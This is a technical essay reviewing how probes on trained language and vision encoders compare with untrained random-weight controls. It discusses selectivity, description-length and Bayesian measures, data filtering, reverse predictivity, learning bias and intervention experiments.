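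Shuffling labels within groups of similar tokens is more informative than shuffling them across all tokens. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes probes for word categories at 32 stages of Pythia-160M's training. One control shuffles the labels only among tokens that are similar in frequency, length and other surface features, so those features should help the control about as much as they help the real probe. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048.

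According to the paper, a 95th-percentile threshold is slightly less strict than requiring a network to beat all 20 null networks. With the usual interpolation, the threshold lies just above the second-highest of the 20 scores, so a network could pass even if one null network scored higher, which would give p = 2/21, or 0.095. Patil and colleagues' null set also has 20 networks, but the 15 trained ones come from only five equations, with three runs of each, so they are not 15 independent draws. Combining them with the untrained networks also makes it unclear which group a network failed to beat. Separate thresholds would avoid this.

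In a more rigorous follow-up experiment, they recorded five predictions before training networks on three new equations, and required probe scores to exceed the threshold by at least 0.05 to pass. One prediction was that the size of the solution, which any network represents, would not pass. All five predictions held. In one case, the probe predicted the equation's diffusion term with an R² of 0.991, compared with a threshold of 0.149. A researcher probing an LSTM could similarly name in advance one property that a probe should predict just as well from the untrained control, such as the identity of the previous word.

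### What to report

- The claim, and which weights the control randomises
- The distribution of the random weights, the forget bias and the treatment of normalisation layers
- The source of the word vectors, and a probe score for those vectors alone
- The layer, width, reading direction, pooling and handling of padding
- The type of probe, the number of labelled examples and the settings tried for each encoder
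- Scores for the majority class, the lexical baseline and BOREP or a short window of words
- The number of random networks, their individual scores and the number of trained networks
- The size of the gap, its p-value and the number of layers and properties tested

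## Can a different probe or measure tell trained from untrained encoders?

Several measures separate trained from untrained encoders more clearly than probe accuracy does. Some penalise a probe for memorising or for needing many examples. Others measure how much of the variation in the activations a property explains. None replaces the untrained control, because an untrained encoder can score well on them too.

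### Why a perfect probe would succeed on both

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an attempt to measure mutual information. If T is the label of a word and R is its activation vector, this is

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Nobody can compute H(T|R) directly, but a probe's expected log loss on new data is never below it. A better probe therefore gives a closer estimate, and Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best one available, however complex. On their view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and an encoder that represents the property.

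This leads to a problem for probing itself. An encoder cannot add information about its input, and it need not lose any either. There are only countably many sentences but a continuum of possible vectors, so two different sentences almost certainly never get the same vectors. In principle, then, one could recover the sentence S from the vectors that BERT computes for it, which means that

I(T;S) = I(T;BERT(S)).

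This argument also applies to untrained encoders, because a random LSTM gives different sentences different states for almost every choice of weights. A perfect probe with unlimited data would therefore do equally well on a trained encoder and an untrained one. The argument ignores limited numerical precision, which matters when an LSTM's traces of early words quickly become tiny.

Real probes can miss information that a representation contains. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much more information about parts of speech BERT's vectors hold than fastText word vectors, which ignore context. The estimate was negative in six of eleven languages. The true value cannot be negative, because BERT's vectors determine the word and therefore its fastText vector. The probes had failed to extract all the information from a limited number of examples. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers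 should study how easily a probe can extract information instead of how much there is, but they do not define ease of extraction.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide one definition. They choose a family V of allowed probes and define the usable information in Z about Y as

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z).

Here H_V(Y|Z) is the lowest expected log loss a probe in the family can reach with access to Z, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without Z. Suppose Z consists of two random bits and Y is 1 if they differ. A linear probe can do no better than guess, so the usable information is zero, even though the two bits determine Y. If a network adds the product of the bits as a third number, a linear probe can compute Y as bit 1 + bit 2 − 2 × product, and the usable information rises to one bit.

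Computation can therefore create usable information, so training can make a difference even if it adds no information in the ordinary sense. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) likewise distinguishes total from linearly usable information. But a random nonlinear layer can also create usable information, so this definition alone does not separate trained from untrained encoders.

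### Subtracting the score on random tags

Hewitt and Liang call their test with random tags a control task. Each word keeps its random tag in every sentence, so "running" might be a determiner throughout. They subtract the score on this task from the score on the real one to get a probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags.

This table compares two layers of ELMo with an untrained LSTM that used ELMo's word vectors. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and the last column is for a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

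| Encoder | Real tags, linear probe | Random tags, linear probe | Selectivity, linear probe | Selectivity, hidden-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 8.8 |

The untrained LSTM nearly matched ELMo's second layer in accuracy, but its selectivity was 10.8 points lower. Hewitt and Liang infer that a probe on the second layer relies less on recognising words and must therefore use something ELMo learned.

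Selectivity depends more on the probe than on the encoder. Reducing the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity on ELMo's first layer from 4.5 to 16.6 points, while accuracy on real tags fell by only 0.1. Dropout, the most common way to constrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the best possible probe for the random tags is a lookup table, so a researcher who maximises selectivity chooses probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise probes for memorising, since knowing a language includes memorising words.

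*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. It tagged 94.3 per cent of words correctly with real tags and 74.5 per cent with random ones. This made it the least selective of the probes compared, but other experiments in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper therefore questions whether accuracy on random tags comes from the probe alone.

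Hewitt and Liang's own results support this doubt, since the same linear probe got between 65.2 and 75.7 per cent of the random tags right, depending on the encoder. Selectivity therefore also reflects how well an encoder preserves word identity, and an encoder could become more selective just by losing that information. High selectivity is not enough to show learning either, since the LSTM with untrained recurrent weights reached 20.6 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property. That may be so, but the property could come from the word vectors and the architecture.

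Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when inserted into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could succeed by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control.

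### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the length of a message. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender can use a probe to compress the labels. A label the probe gives a probability of 0.5 takes one bit, and a label it gives a probability of 0.99 takes about 0.014 bits. The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, however, so the message length must also account for learning or describing it.

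The online code covers this cost by sending the labels in blocks. The sender encodes the first block without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels in block i+1 | activations),

where p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. The blocks grow from 0.1 per cent of the data to half of it. An encoder gets a short code if a probe needs few examples to predict well, so this measure captures in one number the small-data collapse that Zhang and Bowman found in untrained LSTMs.

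The variational code sends a description of the probe as well:

L = KL(β‖α) − E_β [Σ log₂ p_θ(label | activation)].

Here α is a distribution over the probe's weights θ that both sides agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The first term is the code length for the probe, and the second is the code length for the labels.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to ELMo and to a copy that kept ELMo's word vectors but had random weights above them. For parts of speech, probes on the first layer reached 95.7 per cent accuracy with the random model and 97.8 per cent with the trained one. The online code was 294 kilobits for the random model, about 50 per cent longer than the 192 kilobits for the trained model.

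This difference looks much larger than two points of accuracy, but the two measures have different scales. A fairer comparison takes ELMo's word vectors as the starting point and asks how much of the trained layer's improvement the random layer also achieved:

| Task | By accuracy | By online code | By variational code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 68% | 62% | 77% |
| Constituents | 16% | 12% | 53% |
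| Grammatical relations | 72% | 68% | 71% |
| Named entities | 44% | 38% | 46% |
| Semantic roles | 31% | 9% | 57% |
| Coreference | 27% | none | 41% |
| Relations between nouns | 69% | 58% | 51% |

Description length does not consistently separate trained from untrained encoders better than accuracy does. The random layer fares worse under the online code than under accuracy on every task, but often only slightly. Under the variational code, it fares better than under accuracy on five of the seven tasks. Voita and Titov report that the two codes agree, which is roughly true for the trained layers, but the codes can differ considerably for random layers. On semantic roles, for example, the random layer's online code is 365 kilobits long and its variational code is 306.

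A clearer advantage of description length is its stability. On part-of-speech tagging, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second with one random seed for the probe (97.48 against 97.31 per cent) and lower accuracy with another (97.38 against 97.48), but the order of the code lengths did not change. Description length also revealed memorisation that accuracy did not. A probe on ELMo's word vectors was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3 against 93.7 per cent), but the online code was 302 kilobits long for the random tags and 173 for the real ones.

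Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that description length is inherently better than accuracy for comparing encoders. For a simple model with p parameters and n examples, a standard approximation of the length needed to describe the model is (p/2) log n, regardless of the data. For the same probe, this length should therefore be the same on a trained encoder as on an untrained one.

The approximation does not seem to fit these probes, though. A linear probe for 48 tags on ELMo's 1,024-dimensional vectors has about 49,000 parameters. With two million examples, the formula gives a codelength of over 500 kilobits, while the whole online code for a larger probe took only 192 kilobits. A trained probe evidently uses much less of the freedom in its parameters than the formula assumes, and how much it uses can depend on the encoder.

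*Pareto Probing* (2020) proposes training many probes on each encoder and plotting the best accuracy at each level of complexity, rather than combining accuracy and complexity into one message length. The researcher must choose a measure of complexity, and a different choice could change how the encoders rank.

### Do untrained encoders win by overfitting?

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, propose a Bayesian measure, the model evidence. It is the probability that a probe of a given design assigns to the correct labels before it has seen any of them:

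p(labels | activations, P) = ∫ p(labels | activations, θ) p(θ | P) dθ.

P is the probe's design, including its number of layers and its penalty on large weights, and θ is the probe's weights. The integral averages over all the weights that the design allows. For example, ten words that each have one of two labels can be labelled in 1,024 ways. A probe that can fit all of these equally well gives the correct labelling a probability of 1/1,024. A simpler probe that can produce only four labellings gives it 1/4, provided the correct one is among them. Immer and colleagues choose the design with the highest evidence separately for each encoder, so that an unsuitable probe doesn't put any encoder at a disadvantage.

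Immer and colleagues found that random representations never had higher evidence than pre-trained ones across 28 tasks. They call earlier results where random representations matched or beat trained ones, such as Zhang and Bowman's, nonsensical and write that such results "simply indicate overfitting".

Their experiments cannot support this claim because they did not include an untrained encoder. Their random representation was Gaussian noise drawn anew for each word in each sentence, like Bei and colleagues' control. They also tested a fixed random vector for each word, which identifies the word but carries no information about its context, whereas an untrained LSTM's state does carry information about context.

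Overfitting also means doing well on training data and badly on new data, but the untrained encoders in the earlier studies did well on held-out sentences. Their probes may well have memorised words and word combinations, which helps on new sentences if the same combinations recur.

Voita and Titov's variational code is a better test, since it is an upper bound on the negative logarithm of the evidence. On all seven tasks, the code for ELMo's random first layer was shorter than the code for the trained word vectors alone. If the random layer had only given the probe more material to overfit, describing the probe should have lengthened the code by more than any improvement in predicting the labels shortened it. The random recurrent weights must therefore have supplied useful context, which is a real effect of the architecture.

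A random encoder can score well without useful recurrent structure. Wieting and Kiela's random projection, which has no recurrence, matched their random LSTM on average, so width and good word vectors can be enough on some tasks. But Immer and colleagues wrongly treat untrained encoders as noise in their explanation.

### How much of the similarity comes from the test data?

Memorising helps a probe more on some test sets than on others. Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed test items that occur in the training data with only one label, which widened the gap between BERT and random BERT on part-of-speech tags. Across the 17 edge-probing data sets they examined, the share of such items ranged from 3 per cent for relations between nouns to 98 per cent for one set of part-of-speech tags.

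The filter reduced accuracy more for the random copy, whose word vectors were also random, than for BERT in 11 of the 17 data sets. Its effect on the accuracy gap between the two varied, as these results for probes with a hidden layer show. The gaps before filtering are calculated from the reported falls in accuracy.

| Task | Items removed | Gap before, in points | Gap after, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
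| Named entities (CoNLL-2003) | 87% | 12 | 29 |
| Semantic roles | 32% | 25 | 29 |
| Relations between nouns | 3% | 39 | 39 |
| Whether two words are linked in the parse (Penn Treebank) | 68% | 8 | 7 |

For named entities, memorising had hidden more than half of the gap between the trained encoder and its random copy. For relations between nouns, the gap was already large and there was little to remove. On the parsing task, the gap stayed small even though the filter removed most of the items, so something other than memorising must explain the random copy's good score.

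Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that more elaborate probes may be unnecessary once researchers clean the data. Their results, which come only from transformers, support this for tagging and named entities. An untrained LSTM with trained word vectors would probably lose less from the filter, because the vector of an unfamiliar word would still resemble those of similar words.

### Comparing similarities instead of predicting labels

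Researchers can also compare representations without training a probe, using representational similarity analysis. They measure how similar each pair of inputs is in two ways, for example by activations and by pronunciation, and then correlate the two sets of similarities. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, compared this method with ordinary probes on three networks that process speech. One was a recurrent network trained to match spoken captions with images, and the other two were a recurrent network and a transformer trained to transcribe speech.

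They applied each method at two scales. Locally, a linear probe predicted the phoneme, or speech sound, from the activations at a single moment, and the similarity analysis tested whether moments with the same phoneme had similar activations. Globally, they pooled the activations over a whole utterance. The probe then predicted which phonemes occurred in the utterance, and the similarity analysis compared pairs of utterances using

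similarity(a, b) = 1 − edits(a, b) / length of the longer,

where edits(a, b) is the number of phonemes one must insert, delete or replace to turn one utterance into the other. "Cat" and "cap" differ in one of three phonemes, so their similarity is 0.67.

With pooled activations, both methods clearly separated trained from random networks. With local activations, the similarity analysis gave low correlations for both trained and random networks. The local probe separated the trained transformer from its random version, but it scored nearly as well on random recurrent networks as on trained ones. Chrupała and colleagues write that if they had used only this probe, they would have concluded that training hardly affects how recurrent networks represent speech sounds.

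Phonemes became easier to decode in higher layers of the random recurrent networks, while scores stayed flat across the layers of the random transformer. Chrupała and colleagues attribute this difference to the recurrent connections, which mix in features from the moments just before. This context helps because a phoneme lasts for several time steps. A random transformer mixes in all the other moments of the utterance, which makes its activations close to random.

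Chrupała and colleagues recommend pooled measures as a complement to local ones, partly because pooled measures separate trained from random networks so clearly. But a large gap does not prove that a measure is better, because pooling may simply degrade the random network's representations. They report that averaging over time brought the random recurrent networks' activations close to zero, which left them uninformative. Small values can still differ between utterances, so rescaling each dimension before fitting the probe might have narrowed the gap. The local and pooled results also measure different things, since the local ones concern the sound at a given moment and the pooled ones concern a whole utterance.

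### Predicting the activations from the property

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, begin with a result about random features that, unlike Cover's theorem, also applies to new inputs. Suppose that a random network turns an input x into a vector f(x). For many kinds of random network, as the width grows, the product f(x)·f(x′) approaches a fixed function κ(x, x′), called a kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are. A weighted sum of similarities to example inputs x₁, x₂, and so on can approximate any sufficiently smooth property z:

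z(x) ≈ Σ aᵢ κ(x, xᵢ) ≈ Σ aᵢ f(x)·f(xᵢ) = w·f(x), where w = Σ aᵢ f(xᵢ).

The last expression is a linear probe with weights w. So a linear probe on a wide enough random network can predict any such property, and accurate decoding does not show that the property organises the representation.

Kutluozen and colleagues describe the opposite extreme as a linear world model, in which the activations are almost a linear function of the chosen properties:

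f(x) = W z(x) + μ + ε(x).

W is a matrix, μ is a constant vector, and ε, the part that the properties do not explain linearly, is small. Three proposed tests measure how close a network comes to this form.

Reverse predictivity uses a linear regression to predict the activations from the properties, rather than the properties from the activations. The reverse R² is the share of the activations' total variance that this regression explains. Suppose a network has 100 units with equal variance, two of which hold an object's horizontal and vertical position while the other 98 vary independently. A probe can decode the position perfectly, but the reverse R² is only 0.02. With two properties, the reverse R² cannot exceed the share of variance explained by the two largest principal components of the activations.

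Spectral concentration measures how well r independent properties explain the r largest components. It is the reverse R² for those components after scaling them to equal variance, so that each counts equally. Out-of-distribution transfer tests whether a probe trained under one condition, such as one drawing style, still works under another.

Kutluozen and colleagues checked the tests in a simulation. They drew two numbers at random and passed them through 256 fixed random cosine functions, whose outputs went into a two-layer network. Some networks kept their random weights. The others learned to report the two original numbers through a linear readout, with or without weight decay, which penalises large weights. These are the results for networks with 1,024 units:

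| Network | Forward R² (ordinary linear probe) | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The reverse R² could distinguish the networks, but the ordinary probe could not. Kutluozen and colleagues explain the effect of weight decay by the size of the readout's weights. Reading a number from a direction with little variance requires large weights, which weight decay penalizes, so training with it tends to give the two numbers more of the network's variance. The two largest principal components held 99.6 per cent of the variance in the network trained with weight decay, compared with 25 per cent in the random network. Transfer was less useful for telling the networks apart, because wide random networks did nearly as well as trained ones.

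The simulation favours the trained networks because their task was to report exactly the properties in the test. A network trained for another purpose need not devote most of its variance to properties that a researcher chooses later. Kutluozen and colleagues found this in vision models. They generated scenes of people and animals in two drawing styles and tested DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. The positions of the figures explained 18 per cent of the variance in its summary vector for each image, compared with 2 per cent for a random copy. In one drawing style, the trained model reached 35 per cent of its ceiling and the random copy reached 5 per cent.

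Training a probe on one style and testing it on the other lowered its average correlation with the true positions from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one, so the gap between the two models hardly changed.

Training can lower the reverse R². On two standard datasets of artificial images, probes decoded the properties better from trained encoders than from random copies, but the trained encoders had a lower reverse R². Most of the random copies' variance lay in a few directions, which left less unrelated variance to lower the score. Probes also decoded positions better from larger DINOv3 models than from smaller ones, although positions accounted for less of the larger models' variance. A low reverse R² therefore rules out a linear world model of the chosen properties, but the network may still have learned about them during training.

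Kutluozen and colleagues tested feedforward networks and vision models, not recurrent ones. In an untrained recurrent network, contraction may produce high scores for recent inputs. For example, when the single unit that averages its old state with the new symbol is fed a long random string of two equally likely symbols, the last symbol alone explains 75 per cent of the unit's variance, and the last two explain 94 per cent. Spectral concentration would probably be high too, because the largest principal component of Gallicchio and Micheli's untrained 100-unit network followed the last symbol almost linearly.

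A trained LSTM might instead have a low reverse R² for a property it had learned. Suppose it has 500 independent units of equal variance and uses one to remember whether the subject is singular or plural. A probe could decode the subject's number perfectly, but that property would explain only 0.2 per cent of the variance across the units. For recurrent encoders, a researcher would therefore need to compute the reverse R² for an untrained control too, and to choose properties that the last few words do not determine.

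## What follows when training adds little to a probe score, or adds much?

Comparing a probe's scores on a trained encoder and its untrained control does not always show whether the network learned the property. One might infer that it did not if training fails to raise the score, or that it did if training raises the score a lot. Each inference relies on an assumption about how learning affects probe scores, and neither assumption holds in general.

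### Does a missing gap mean that the network learned nothing?

The argument from a missing gap runs as follows:

1. A probe predicts the property equally well from the trained encoder and from its untrained control.
2. If the network had learned the property, the probe would do better on the trained encoder.
3. Therefore the network did not learn the property.

A researcher with enough labels and enough random networks can establish premise 1, but premise 2 is often false. The clearest case is when the untrained score is already at its ceiling. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image networks to classify drawings by shape, texture or colour, then fitted linear probes for all three features. A probe could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Training the network to classify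 colour could not raise that score, so the probe showed no gain at that layer even though the network had learned the task.

Training also lowers some scores. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, probes for features that the task did not require usually did worse on trained networks than on untrained ones. A feature whose score stays level while others fall may therefore have kept its score because the network uses it. But a fall doesn't show that a feature was useless for the task. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, the trained AlexNet represented colour almost perfectly, but shape was harder to read from two of its layers than before training.

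A probe can also miss what a network learned if the network represents the property in a form the probe doesn't detect. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied how an LSTM language model keeps track of whether a subject is singular or plural until its verb arrives. Probes trained on the states at all positions read the number well near the subject and the verb but poorly in between, although the model usually gave the correct verb form a higher probability. Giulianelli and colleagues then trained a separate probe for each position and tested it at all the others. The probe from the subject's position did badly later in the sentence, but the probes from the words in between worked at one another's positions. The LSTM seems to represent the number in one form at the subject and in another between the subject and the verb, so a single probe for the whole sentence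 could easily understate what the network has learned.

Finally, a trained network may use information that an untrained one only retains. The molecule network learned to build drug-like molecules, although training made drug-likeness no easier to read. In the extreme case, training changes only the output layer, so every probe score on the hidden states stays the same. Similar probe scores with and without training therefore show only that training did not make the property easier for this type of probe to read at this layer with this many labels.

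### Does a large gap mean that the network learned the property?

The opposite argument has a better start, because a well-matched control does show that training caused the difference:

1. A probe predicts the property much better from the trained encoder than from its untrained control.
2. Only training differs between the two encoders.
3. Training raises the score for a property only if the network learns to represent and use that property.
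4. Therefore the network learned to represent and use it.

Premise 3 is the weak point, because the network may have learned something that only correlates with the probe's labels. For example, training a network to tell news reports from recipes would probably make tense easier to read on similar texts, since reports are mostly in the past tense and recipes are mostly instructions, but the network might represent only the topic. Hermann and Lampinen tested how strong such a correlation has to be, using image networks and a second feature that partly predicted the label. The feature was about equally easy to read at most levels of correlation, and this changed only when the correlation was quite high. A weak correlation is therefore a poor explanation for a large gap, at least in networks like these.

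A high score also does not show that the training task required the property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained bidirectional LSTMs to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe for tense, tested on other sentences, scored 82.8 per cent on this encoder and 82.9 per cent on one trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Most of the information came from pre-trained word vectors. When the vectors started out random, the scores were 63.1 and 63.8 per cent, where chance is 50.

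In an artificial version of the task, Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The letter was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller LSTMs solved the task equally well and made the letter harder to detect, which suggests that spare capacity preserves irrelevant information. They write that models learn to encode such properties incidentally. But they had no untrained LSTM for comparison, and an untrained LSTM also retains much of its input. Their experiments show that a high probe score doesn't prove a model uses a property, but not that training can add much to the score for a property the task doesn't need.

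Zhang and Bowman's autoencoders are better evidence for that, because they didn't need grammatical categories to copy sentences. With 1 per cent of the probe's data, an autoencoder's best layer identified 68.6 per cent of supertags, compared with about 61 per cent for an untrained LSTM. Training probably just made some features of the words easier to read.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the general problem as a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. In one of its examples, researchers report evidence that a concept is linearly decodable as evidence that the network computes it. Comparisons with random networks should address much of this problem, according to the paper. However, they cannot establish whether the trained network uses the information.

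### Why no fixed share belongs to the architecture

The supertag results of Zhang and Bowman show why a trained encoder's score can't be divided into a share due to the architecture and a share due to training. The table gives the lexical baseline in per cent, then the points gained with an untrained LSTM, and then the further points gained with the trained language model.

| Share of probe data | Lexical baseline | Gain from untrained LSTM | Further gain from training | Untrained LSTM's share of total gain |
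|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 71.6 | +13.8 | +7.7 | 64% |
| 10% | 68.3 | +8.7 | +13.1 | 40% |
| 1% | 62.3 | −1.4 | +23.0 | below zero |

The language model's total lead over the baseline stays between 21.5 and 21.8 points, but how that lead is divided changes completely. Using a second untrained LSTM with different random weights would change the last row to −0.3 and +21.9, which is the same pattern. The researcher chooses how much labelled data to give the probe, and that choice changes neither encoder, so the "share" can't be a fact about the encoders alone.

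The split also depends on the scale. With all the data, each of the two steps roughly halves the error rate, so by this measure the architecture and training contribute about equally, rather than 64 to 36.

The contributions do not add up because each depends on the other. Zhang and Bowman also probed the word vectors beneath each LSTM, which makes it possible to separate the two factors:

| Weights | Word vectors, all labels | LSTM, all labels | Word vectors, 1% of labels | LSTM, 1% of labels |
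|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.6 | 85.4 | 59.3 | 60.9 |
| Trained | 72.0 | 93.1 | 67.5 | 83.9 |

With all the labels, adding an LSTM to the word vectors raises the score by 13.8 points if the weights are random and 21.1 if they are trained. Training raises the score of the word vectors by 0.4 points and that of the LSTM by 7.7. The trained LSTM scores 21.5 points higher than the random word vectors. Of these points, the LSTM alone adds 13.8, training alone adds 0.4, and combining the two adds another 7.3. With 1 per cent of the labels, the LSTM alone adds 1.6 points, training alone adds 8.2, and combining them adds another 14.8.

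Recurrence brings information about the surrounding words into the hidden state, where training can organise it. With few labels, the probe gains very little from that information until the encoder has been trained. The joint gain depends on recurrence and training in combination, so it can't be divided into a separate share for each.

### What the starting point reveals about later learning

Enguehard and colleagues describe architectural bias in Bayesian terms, treating an untrained encoder as a sample from the architecture's prior over functions. An untrained control measures this bias but not learning bias, because training can favour a function that almost no random network computes.

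Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared LSTMs and transformers both before and after training. They measured the sensitivity of functions that give one of two answers for each string of bits. If x is a random string and x′ is the same string with one randomly chosen bit flipped, the sensitivity of a function f is

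S(f) = P(f(x) ≠ f(x′)).

A constant function has a sensitivity of 0. Parity, which records whether the number of ones is odd or even, has a sensitivity of 1 because flipping any bit changes the answer. If only 4 bits in a 40-bit string count towards the parity, the sensitivity is 4/40, or 0.1.

With standard initial weights, both architectures had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower. When trained on 30,000 strings of 40 bits, LSTMs easily learned the parity of all 40 bits, while transformers struggled even to fit the training data. When the task was the parity of only 4 of the bits, transformers generalised well, while LSTMs fitted all the training data but stayed close to chance on new strings.

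The LSTMs therefore learned full parity, the most sensitive function possible, but failed on sparse parity, which has low sensitivity, the opposite of what their starting point suggests. Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that full parity needs a memory with only two states, switching between them at every 1, whereas sparse parity needs more states. A linear probe for full parity on an untrained LSTM would almost certainly score near chance, because the influence of early bits fades, and that score would not indicate that LSTMs learn the function easily.

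These results have limits. When the strings varied in length, the two architectures performed similarly on comparable tasks, and transformers trained on sentiment data did not consistently learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs. Bhattamishra and colleagues also deny that low sensitivity directly explains the transformers' success on sparse parity. One obstacle for transformers arises during training, so a probe on the starting weights cannot detect it. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Hahn and Rofin that sensitive functions correspond to sharp solutions for transformers, meaning that small changes to the weights ruin those solutions.

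A network's state before training sometimes predicts what it will learn. When two features predicted the label equally well, Hermann and Lampinen's image networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. Before training, probes could also read colour best and texture worst. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for sufficiently long inputs, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has at least one input for which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. It also reports that the bias towards low sensitivity to such flips persists after training.

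The theorem also predicts that transformers effectively cannot learn a function that returns the first bit of a string, since flipping that bit always changes the answer. But Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers learned single-bit functions almost perfectly on strings of up to 700 bits. The two results may be compatible, because the proof concerns sufficiently long inputs and a random test set can miss rare failures. Still, the theorem is a poor guide to what transformers can learn at these lengths.

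The function a network computes at initialisation can predict what it learns without causing it. *Neural Redshift* (2024) tests an earlier conclusion that the complexity of this initial function influences what the network learns. Training started from weights that computed a complex function, in an architecture biased towards simple ones, and the networks did not end up with complex solutions. This suggests that the architecture shapes both the initial function and the learned one.

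### Testing what an LSTM can carry from music to Spanish

A more direct way to study learning is to train a network on one kind of data and measure how much this helps with another. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, trained three-layer LSTMs to predict the next symbol in various sequences. They then froze the recurrent weights and trained only the word embeddings on Spanish. No Spanish word shared an embedding with a symbol from the first corpus, so any benefit had to come from the recurrent weights. These are the average perplexities on Spanish text, where lower is better:

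| First training corpus | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words, all equally likely | 514 |
| Random words with Spanish frequencies | 493 |
| Piano music | 256 |
| Nested pairs of symbols | 171 |
| Pairs that may cross | 170 |
| Java code | 139 |
| Japanese | 108 |
| English | 85 |
| Spanish | 52 |

In the two corpora of pairs, every symbol occurs twice, like an opening and a closing bracket. Only the nested version is hierarchical, but both helped equally. An LSTM can evidently improve a lot on Spanish by learning to look back for a matching symbol, even without any hierarchy in its training data. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky note that the LSTMs trained on nested pairs may still have learned the hierarchy.

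The comparison lacks an untrained LSTM, and the networks trained on random words are not a good substitute. When words are drawn independently, the best prediction ignores all previous words, so training doesn't reward the network for retaining context and may even reduce its ability to do so. An untrained LSTM retains some information about recent words and might have scored better than 493. If so, part of the apparent benefit of training on music would exist only because training on random words made the baseline worse.

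The method measures what particular training data add to the recurrent weights. To measure the architecture's learning bias, researchers would have to train several architectures on the same corpora with the same procedure. They have at least extended the approach to transformers. In *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky trained transformers on artificial structured data before fine-tuning them on English, Japanese and Basque. *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) reports that training on music helps transformers with language too, and suggests that a way of tracking distant dependencies transfers through the attention weights.

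### What interventions add

An intervention on the activations can show whether a network uses a property. Giulianelli and colleagues tested this with their probes for singular and plural. In the LSTM's second layer, the probe was right 90 per cent of the time on sentences where the model preferred the correct verb, but only 62 per cent where it preferred the wrong one. They then used the probes to adjust the hidden states just after the subject, and the model chose the correct verb much more often. This is better evidence of learning than a large gap between the probe scores of trained and untrained networks, because it connects the information in the states to the model's behaviour.

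Many researchers test whether a network needs a property by deleting the single direction that a linear probe uses and checking whether the network's performance falls. This deletion may not remove the property. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that a new probe trained after the deletion usually recovered the original accuracy. If a state holds two copies of a value, for example, deleting the copy that the probe used leaves the other intact. The network's performance may then stay the same even if the network needs the value, or collapse because the network relied on the deleted copy.

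Jiang instead deleted directions one at a time, training a new probe each time, and compared the damage with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. In LSTMs trained to track parity, deleting 100 of a layer's 128 directions this way removed 97 per cent of the accuracy above chance, while deleting 100 random directions removed none. But a new probe could still read parity correctly 86 per cent of the time. The LSTMs therefore depended on the deleted directions, but the experiment did not test how they would perform once probes could no longer read parity. In one run with Mamba, a newer recurrent architecture, the deletions did reduce the probe's accuracy to chance, and the model still solved the task.

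An untrained network cannot serve as a control for experiments of this kind. Jiang measures the damage as

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance).

An untrained network already performs at chance, so the numerator and denominator are both about zero. A researcher could train a readout on the random states to produce some competent behaviour, but an intervention would then reveal what the readout uses. Jiang therefore uses random directions within the same trained network as the control.

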